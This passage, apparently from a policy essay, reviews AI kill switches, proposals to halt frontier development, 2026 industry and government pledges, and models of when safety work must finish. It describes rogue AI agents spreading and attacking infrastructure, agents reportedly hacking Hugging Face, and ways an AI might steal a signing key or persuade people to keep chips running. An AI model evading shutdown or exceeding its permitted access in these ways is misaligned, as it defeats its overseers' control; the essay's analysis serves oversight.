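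Their first problem was deciding who was responsible. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attacker was China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A government that blamed China might threaten retaliation, whereas one that blamed a rogue AI might urgently need China's help to switch off infected computers. Choosing wrongly could make the right response impossible later, so the participants wanted a way to identify an attacker quickly.

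Many also thought that the United States lacked the means to respond. They said that if a rogue AI was behind the attack, it had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger critical infrastructure and a detailed plan written before any crisis.

The exercise can't show whether a real response would fail, since the scenario determined how far the agents had spread. It is better evidence about how people would decide what to do, because participants who knew the exercise was about AI still had to ask whether an AI was responsible. Real officials would start with less of a hint.

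### Why people might not use a switch they have

Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch would be trivial to build, the incentives are "just not aligned" with using it. A company that turns off its model loses revenue and may lose ground to its rivals, but it bears only part of the harm if it leaves a dangerous model running. It may therefore be in the company's interest to wait for much stronger evidence of danger than the public would want.

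Suppose that shutting down a model for a day costs the company $20 million and its customers another $180 million. If the model is dangerous, leaving it on will do $20 billion of damage, all of which a shutdown would prevent. The company expects to pay $200 million of that damage, so it expects to save money by shutting down only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. Counting everyone's losses, a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance is above 1%. If the chance is between 1% and 10%, a company that considers only its own costs will leave the model on, even though the public would be better off with it off.

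Making the company liable for more of the damage would narrow that gap. Giving the decision to someone else would too, although an outsider would usually know less about the system.

Companies and governments alike would find it harder to shut down AI systems they depend on. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch off a system, and physical access to it, yet be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. The problem seems to be growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is advancing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

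A working backup can make a shutdown much easier to justify. If a simpler system reduced the customers' losses in the example from $180 million to $30 million, shutting down would be worthwhile for everyone together once the chance of danger exceeded 0.25%, rather than 1%, even if nobody got better at detecting the danger. But the backup has to be independent of the system it replaces, and people have to keep the skills to run it. A hospital that kept its old software would gain little if nobody there still knew how to use it.

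The RAND exercise showed that people also disagree about what they are seeing. In addition, most warnings of a rare danger will be false. For example, a service might have a million sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless sessions would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine would be real. No company would shut down the whole service over a warning that is wrong more than 99% of the time, and staff who see a thousand false alarms a day will find it hard to take the next one seriously.

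Suspending only the nine flagged sessions would be sensible, since it would interrupt about one session in a thousand. People can act on weak evidence when the first step causes little disruption and can be reversed, which is a good reason to have many small off switches instead of one large one. Suspending the flagged sessions would work less well if the danger came from something all the sessions shared, such as a hidden aim in the model, because the same model would keep running in the rest.

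Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, describes a kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He told Hall that such measures depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. A company can set a rule before a crisis for which evidence requires a pause and who may order it, so that nobody has to argue for losing $20 million in the middle of one. The company could still abandon the rule when it became expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, so a rule that outsiders can enforce is more valuable than one the company can rewrite.

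### Proposals for a legal kill switch

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

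The bill would let Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that this means a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. An advantage of this definition is that officials would not have to prove the model had any aims, hidden or not. But agents often do things their developers did not intend, so much would depend on which of those actions officials judged risky enough to justify intervention.

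The bill would help most with the third step on Colgan and colleagues' ladder, where a developer shuts down its own model. It would also let the government overrule a developer reluctant to lose revenue. It would help less in their example of the hacking firm, because the developer has licensed out the model and has no control over the agent. Congress could close that gap by forbidding such licences or placing the same duty on firms that adapt a model. But a duty on developers would not recover weights they had already published.

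Colgan and colleagues say that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks lawmakers haven't settled even who should decide. He calls it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The House bill names an official but leaves what to shut off, and when, largely to that official's judgement. A government could also abuse the power by threatening to switch off a company's main product for reasons unrelated to safety.

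Interest in ways to shut down AI grew in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for slowing AI progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the possibility of mandatory kill switches. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that people "always have something to stop them". His claim is reasonable for an AI on known servers whose owner cooperates, but it is hard to reconcile with what Colgan and colleagues found about cases where the owner doesn't.

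Congress still moved slowly. The House bill was in committee on 15 September, according to Hall. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill-switch bill the next day, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator Josh Hawley had a separate safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the three senators' proposals had a timetable for a vote.

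### Chips that stop without a signal

Most kill switches need somebody to send an order and something to carry it out. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested the reverse to Hall. Each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if none arrived.

Chips that stop working when they no longer receive a signal would avoid several of the problems on Colgan and colleagues' ladder. A data-centre operator could not keep them running by ignoring a shutdown order or switching to backup generators. Disconnecting the chips from the network would stop them, not just isolate them. If the signal were cryptographically signed, an AI could not easily forge it, though it might steal the signing key or persuade someone to keep sending the signal.

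The authorities would still need to know which chips to stop. If every chip relied on the same signal, withholding it would halt all of them, including those running hospitals and the defences against the rogue AI. Separate signals would let officials stop only the chips the AI was using, if they knew which ones those were. If they didn't, they could stop one group at a time and see whether the attack weakened, without sending anyone to the buildings where the chips were kept.

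An accidental interruption to the signal could be very damaging. A signalling service that worked 99.99% of the time would still be down for about 53 minutes a year, and every chip would stop within a minute of each failure. Letting chips run for an hour without a signal would prevent most of these accidents but also give a rogue AI another hour. Hostile states and criminals would have a strong reason to attack the service, and governments might not want another country to control the signal to their chips.

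The design would also not work on chips already in use unless their makers could add it through an update. A government that wanted to rely on it would have to require it years before an emergency, and then either wait for the older chips to wear out or keep track of who had them.

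## Whether development can be halted

A government that knew where every large group of AI chips was could stop a rogue system in an emergency and check that nobody was using the chips to train a more capable one. Work toward superintelligence currently takes equipment that is expensive, bulky and hard to hide, so inspectors could leave almost everyone alone. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, which would be true if a few people could build it with ordinary computers.

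### What inspectors could count

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing others, can do roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, so a single H100 would take about 3,200 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 11,600 H100s working together.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, 11,600 would cost around $360 million, and with cooling they would draw about 16 megawatts, roughly as much as 13,000 American homes. Only a handful of companies make such chips, so inspectors could start at the factories and follow each shipment to its destination. The people with the skills to advance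 the most capable systems are fairly easy to count too. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them.

A large building full of chips is much easier to find than an idea, so AI's dependence on massive infrastructure could help governments monitor a slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suggests that this dependence would instead complicate monitoring, and more buildings do mean more inspections. Amodei complained in January that nobody has a way to enforce a halt. That is true now, but it may not stay true, because governments could build an enforcement system around the chips if they wanted one.

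### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted an agreement to show what a ban on superintelligence might look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. Each would keep its own ways to check on the other, since neither is likely to rely on shared inspectors alone.

The main rule limits the size of new training runs:

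| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough that it would ban new training runs as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. That run took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Companies could keep using the models they already had. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce something dangerous.

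To enforce the limit, the coalition would first have to find the chips that companies already own. Its members would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of chips that stay hidden, not their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing. Anyone who could gather and power those could finish a run of 10^26 operations in twelve days.

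Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s' worth of chips outside a monitored site. That many could reach the lower limit in about a week, but the upper one would take two years. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to monitored sites. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might report whether the owner was training a new model or running an old one, which would reduce the need for inspections.

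The most controversial part is a ban on research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Without it, a limit on computing power would gradually lose its effect, because better methods let a developer get more ability from the same number of operations. The coalition would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. It would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. It would also inspect the medium-sized training runs, since an unfamiliar method in one of them would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

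Scher and colleagues think the halt would have to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and ignored everyone else, another developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways.

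Other governments might have to act very fast if one broke the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The agreement lets companies keep their chips, so a government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a twelve-day training run before sanctions had any effect. Dismantling the chips and the chip factories would extend the warning to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning to get an agreement that governments might sign.

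They also accept that a government could misuse the power to watch researchers and centralise computing. They answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts it is coming would see only the new surveillance and have good reason to object.

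Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might have to last until alignment researchers had a record of success several years long and there was broad agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They expect this could take decades, and they say governments don't yet have the will to begin. They therefore suggest starting with measures that build trust and openness between states, and adding the more burdensome parts later.

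### Aguirre's gates

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence. He defines it as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. He doesn't object to systems that have only one or two of these properties. For example, a program can predict how proteins fold far better than any scientist and still be a tool.

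He proposes four measures. Companies would report the computing power they use, in a standard form that others could check. Governments would cap the computing power used to train a model and the computing power used to run one. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Finally, the most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built them.

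The cap on running a model is a useful addition to MIRI's agreement, which deals mainly with training. A system that works a hundred times faster than its supervisors is hard to correct even if it is no cleverer than they are, as Wiener pointed out in 1960. Strict liability would also change incentives within a single country without a treaty. But it would do little to deter a company that expected to be bankrupt, or the courts to be gone, if its system caused a catastrophe.

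Aguirre's definition has become harder to apply since March 2025, when he could say that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. Developers have since built their strongest general models into agents that work alone for long periods, and customers can turn a plain chatbot into an agent themselves. Regulators would have to decide how much autonomy was too much and then control what customers did with a model after buying it. An inspector can count operations, though that is a cruder way to draw the line.

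### How a halt would wear down

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year. Applied to the run of 10^26 operations, that gives:

| Years from now | Operations for the same ability | H100s for a 100-day run | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,600 | $360 million |
| 3 | 4 × 10^24 | 430 | $13 million |
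| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 16 | $500,000 |

After a little over four years, the training run would fit under MIRI's upper limit. After six years, it would fit on the 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring. Inspectors would then have to find hardware the size of a couple of filing cabinets, and OpenAI's leaders would no longer be exaggerating the surveillance needed to stop development.

The threefold yearly fall in the operations needed is an average from years when people did nearly all the research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If the yearly fall is now tenfold, the run would fit on 16 chips in less than three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone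 cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress. A jump like that during a halt could make the limits too generous before anybody noticed.

A halt would slow this decline, because researchers need large experiments to find out which methods work at scale. The ban on research would slow it further. Neither would stop it, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits, and each reduction would bring more people under inspection. A halt is therefore much easier to sustain for five years than for fifty.

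Secret projects are the other danger. Scher and colleagues doubted in 2025 that any government had a large hidden AI facility, but thought this could change as governments came to see what superintelligence would mean for their power. A state that began building one before signing an agreement would have a head start, and inspectors might never find the facility. Smuggling adds to the problem, because once a chip leaves the legal trade, inspectors have to find it by other means. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News. A smuggled delivery of sixteen chips is little threat to a halt today, but on the figures above, one such delivery could be enough to threaten it in six years.

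A limit on training would not restrict the use of models whose weights have already been released. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to load a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Under the draft agreement, anyone could run such a model at home and ask it to look for better training methods. Scher and colleagues recognised that if AI systems became able to do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. They wanted the halt to begin before then. If Amodei is right about the summer of 2026, AI systems have at least begun to reach that point, and an agreement signed now would need stricter terms than the draft.

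### Sabotage in place of agreement

Some strategists expect states to stop one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), argues that a state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it, and would therefore try to sabotage the project. It might start by spying and quietly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none gains by making a bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the great powers.

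This idea is attractive because it requires neither trust nor a signed agreement. Like MIRI's agreement, it relies on sites being detectable, since saboteurs can find the same sites that inspectors can. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest ways to make the standoff safer, such as telling rivals in advance which acts would bring which response and building data centres away from cities.

Governments probably could not detect a rival's attempt to build superintelligence in time to stop it. Unlike a missile launch, the attempt could look like routine work, because the rival's engineers would already be training large models for ordinary reasons, and the decisive step might be a better method that no satellite could photograph. A government might therefore have to choose between waiting for proof, which could come too late, and acting on suspicion, which could start a war over an ordinary commercial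 model.

A threat also has to be believable. Suppose a government thinks that a strike would stop a rival's project but start a war, and that the war would be a tenth as bad as the rival's success. It should strike once it thinks the rival is more than 10% likely to succeed. If it thinks the war would be just as bad as the rival's success, it should never strike, and a rival that knows this can carry on. Deterrence therefore works only if governments are already very frightened of superintelligence. Governments that frightened would have strong reasons to sign an agreement, and would probably find it safer than deterrence.

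Sabotage might not achieve much either. Engineers can restore a damaged run from a backup and rebuild a bombed data centre, and after the first attack they would hide the next data centre or build it underground. That would make later attacks harder and inspection unworkable. The threat of sabotage is probably more useful for enforcing an agreed limit than for replacing one, because if the limit is published, both sides at least know what would provoke an attack.

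### Nuclear weapons and human cloning

Aguirre points out that people have restricted other technologies, including nuclear weapons and the engineering of human beings. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that the 1970s might bring 15 to 25 nuclear powers, but there are only nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large, rare and possible to inspect. AI similarly needs specialized chips, and the plants that make those are also large, rare and possible to inspect.

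AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways, though. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb. AI chips also have thousands of civilian uses, including in hospitals and film studios, while uranium has few. The treaty has also failed several times. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world survived both failures. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive one country building a superintelligence in breach of a ban, so a ban would have to work much better than nuclear arms control has.

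Human cloning shows that a halt can hold with hardly any inspection. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced that it had cloned monkeys, yet nobody has given credible evidence of a cloned child. Many countries have banned human cloning, and the ban has been easy to keep because hardly anyone wants to break it. Cloning a person would earn little money, bring no military advantage and disgust most of the scientist's colleagues, whereas superintelligence could be worth trillions of dollars. The authorities also failed to prevent the nearest thing to a violation. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of twin girls, and he was punished only after they had been born.

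The two cases suggest that a halt needs either something scarce to inspect or a general lack of desire to go ahead. AI development still has something scarce to inspect, but is losing it. The events of 2026 are some evidence about the desire to go ahead.

### The calls for a slower pace

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, so that institutions and alignment research could keep up. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, report that the company wanted a system that would let laboratories check whether rivals had slowed or stopped. Knowing this is what makes waiting together stable in the two-developer game. Anthropic promised to help build the system but gave no details, and it did not promise to slow its own work. It warned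 that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

OpenAI disagreed about who should decide. It had written the day before that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should determine the pace. Others were suspicious of the timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed days earlier to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

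In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. But on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was now helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

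He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well. In his view, studying them to learn how to align stronger models would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models are good subjects for this research, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

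His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts how competitors may coordinate.
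3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes later promises easier to check but does not slow development. Amodei compares this step to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that both men supported Amodei's call. This is some evidence that rivals can at least discuss a slowdown despite competing with each other. It is weak evidence that they would slow down, since a company loses nothing by supporting a limit that nobody has yet imposed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubted that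 the industry should police itself. The leading company does have an interest in a slower race, but that is a reason to let someone else set the pace rather than a reason not to slow down. Karpf also agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse.

### Official promises

The first official response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, leaves the companies to police themselves, and mentions possible future laws. Anthropic's Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

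In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that these controls should ensure models don't enter other systems "in unexpected ways", evidently in response to the summer's break-ins. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

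Auditors could help with a later agreement by giving outsiders some experience in checking what happens inside these companies. But a company could keep every promise in the accord while training larger models as fast as it liked.

November's international statements have the same gap. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, though he has no power to compel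 them.

An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Amodei argued in January that authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped. The essay doesn't commit China to a policy, and a government could publish one like it while developing AI as fast as it can. Still, it is hard to argue that Chinese leaders could never be interested in a limit when the party's journal describes the danger in much the same terms as MIRI. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is similar to the trust-building stage that Scher and colleagues propose starting with.

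### Whether anyone has slowed

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the most advanced systems. Under this law, the government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

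The speed limit is the most concrete part. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This would give people some time to find a model's faults before it influenced later models. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. It also delayed one pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by six weeks while its other research continued.

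The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used its forecasting model to estimate what such waits would achieve if companies applied them to every improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
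| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The group's model estimates the effect of the six-week delay at only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain, and they depend on the group's view of how strongly AI will speed up its own development. A pause in one activity can have so little effect because a company that postpones a training run can spend the time improving its methods, and one that is not yet allowed to use its newest model for research can keep using the previous one.

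So one company has slowed slightly, by its own choice, and could reverse that choice at any time. None of the other promises made in 2026 limits how much computing power anyone may use or how quickly a model may improve. This fits Amodei's view that competition prevents a halt. But no government has yet tried to impose one, so the year's events are poor evidence that a halt is impossible. They are better evidence of how willing companies and governments are to stop.

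Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how much time is needed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Amodei hopes that a year or two would help a lot, and the United States might gain that much time by slowing down without letting China catch up. Lifland thinks that making the danger very small would take many years, which is longer than the U.S. lead, so China would have to slow down too. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, he would restart research and go as slowly as possible without losing the race.

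## When safety work has to be finished

Whether Amodei's extra year or two would be enough depends on how much safety work remains and when the critical threshold arrives. If people cannot correct a system beyond the threshold, they have to finish any safety method it needs before the threshold arrives, and nobody knows when that will be.

### The chance of being late

Suppose five years of safety research remain, each step depends on the one before, and the threshold is equally likely to arrive at any time from two to eight years from now. The research will be late if the threshold arrives within five years. That covers three of the six possible years, so the chance is 50%. If researchers had started a year earlier, four years of work would remain and the chance would be 33%. Other changes have these effects:

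| Change | Time to finish the research | Time until the threshold | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 2 to 8 years | 50% |
| Researchers started a year earlier | 4 years | 2 to 8 years | 33% |
| A slowdown delays the threshold by a year | 5 years | 3 to 9 years | 33% |
| AI development goes at half speed | 5 years | 4 to 16 years | 8% |
| Safety research goes twice as fast | 2.5 years | 2 to 8 years | 8% |
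| The research takes 50% longer than expected | 7.5 years | 2 to 8 years | 92% |

A slowdown helps only if safety research keeps up its pace. If AI development and safety research both went at half speed, the research would take ten years, the threshold would arrive in four to sixteen years, and the chance of finishing the research late would still be 50%. Safety research could slow down if a halt took away the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

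On these assumptions, the waiting periods that Amodei proposed in November would only slightly reduce the chance of safety work being late. If they delayed the threshold by about two months, as Lifland estimates for fully automated AI research, that chance would fall from 50% to about 47%. Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would lower it by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Researchers who plan for the middle of the range have an even chance of being late, which is far too high if lateness could be disastrous. To cut that chance to 5%, they would have to finish within 2.3 years, so they would have needed to start 2.7 years earlier. The range could also be wrong. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, described 14 common mistakes about AI timelines in a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin.

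Finishing safety work late would not always end in disaster. The system might turn out to be aligned anyway, or unfinished methods might be good enough. The calculation also assumes that there is a threshold, which some people doubt.

Money that arrives late is a poor substitute for an early start, because hiring more researchers shortens only the work that they can divide among themselves. Adding people to a two-year study of whether a model stays honest, for example, doesn't make it finish sooner. Suppose that three of the five years consist of steps that must happen in order, and two consist of work that many people can share. Doubling the staff would cut the total to four years and the chance of being late to 33%. Ten times the staff would cut the total to 3.2 years. No number of people could cut it below three years, which would still leave a 17% chance of being late. New staff can even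 slow the work at first, because experienced researchers have to train them.

### Work for now and work for later

Much safety work doesn't depend on what the first dangerous system looks like. A company can guard its model weights and rehearse a shutdown years before that system exists, since both would be useful for almost any model.

| Work | When people can do it | What they would gain by waiting |
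|---|---|---|
| Theory, such as Thornley's theorems about shutdown | Now | A better idea of which kinds of system matter |
| Security for weights and test machines | Now, with regular upgrades | Knowledge of the latest attacks |
| Laws, treaties and inspections | Now, though they take years | Clearer evidence to show lawmakers |
| Shutdown plans and backup systems | Now, with regular rehearsals | Details of where a system runs and who depends on it |
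| Tests for dangerous abilities and hidden aims | Partly now, on weaker models | A system that resembles the dangerous one |
| Correcting the faults of a particular model | Only once the model exists | The work cannot start any earlier |

Waiting has advantages for work on the models themselves. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning stronger ones. But the prospect of faster research later is rarely a good reason to do nothing now. Suppose that in two years better models will let safety researchers work twice as fast. If they wait until then to start, they will finish 4.5 years from now, with a 42% chance of being late. If they start now and speed up later, they will finish in 3.5 years, with a 25% chance of being late. Even if the first two years' work proved useless, they would finish no later than if they had waited. Waiting is better only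 if early work uses up people or money that researchers will need later, or commits them to a bad approach.

Governments have more reason to worry about committing too early, because a bad law can be hard to repeal. David Collingridge described the problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, society depends on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

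Amodei uses it to explain what Anthropic did in 2023 and 2024. The company suspected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know how best to test for that or prevent it, so detailed laws might have missed the main dangers. In 2025 and 2026 it instead supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, and worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind progress in AI.

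The dilemma matters less for measures that would help whatever form the danger takes, such as incident reporting and protection against theft. Acting too late could also be worse with superintelligence than with most technologies. Replacing cars with something safer would be very expensive, but still possible. If there is a critical threshold, nobody could make the equivalent change to a superintelligence that had crossed it. That is a good reason for governments to act on weaker evidence than they usually want, particularly when they can reverse a measure that proves unnecessary.

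### The price of delay

Delay also means more deaths if superintelligence would save lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In this paper he considers only the interests of people alive today.

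His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* that it kills everyone, gives an average of 1,400(1 − *x*) years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

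Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a steady fraction each year as safety research advances, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Average lifespan is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk is already below that level, waiting costs more than it gains. The formula gives these results:

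| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. Very fast research soon makes a launch safe enough, while very slow research reduces the risk too little to give people much reason to wait. Bostrom also tries versions of the model in which people value distant years less or dislike gambling with their lives. These changes mostly lengthen the waits, though not dramatically.

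The formula overstates how many people would die in the near term while waiting. It uses a yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population each year. With the lower rate, the nine-year wait in the table becomes about 20 years. The right figure is between the two, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

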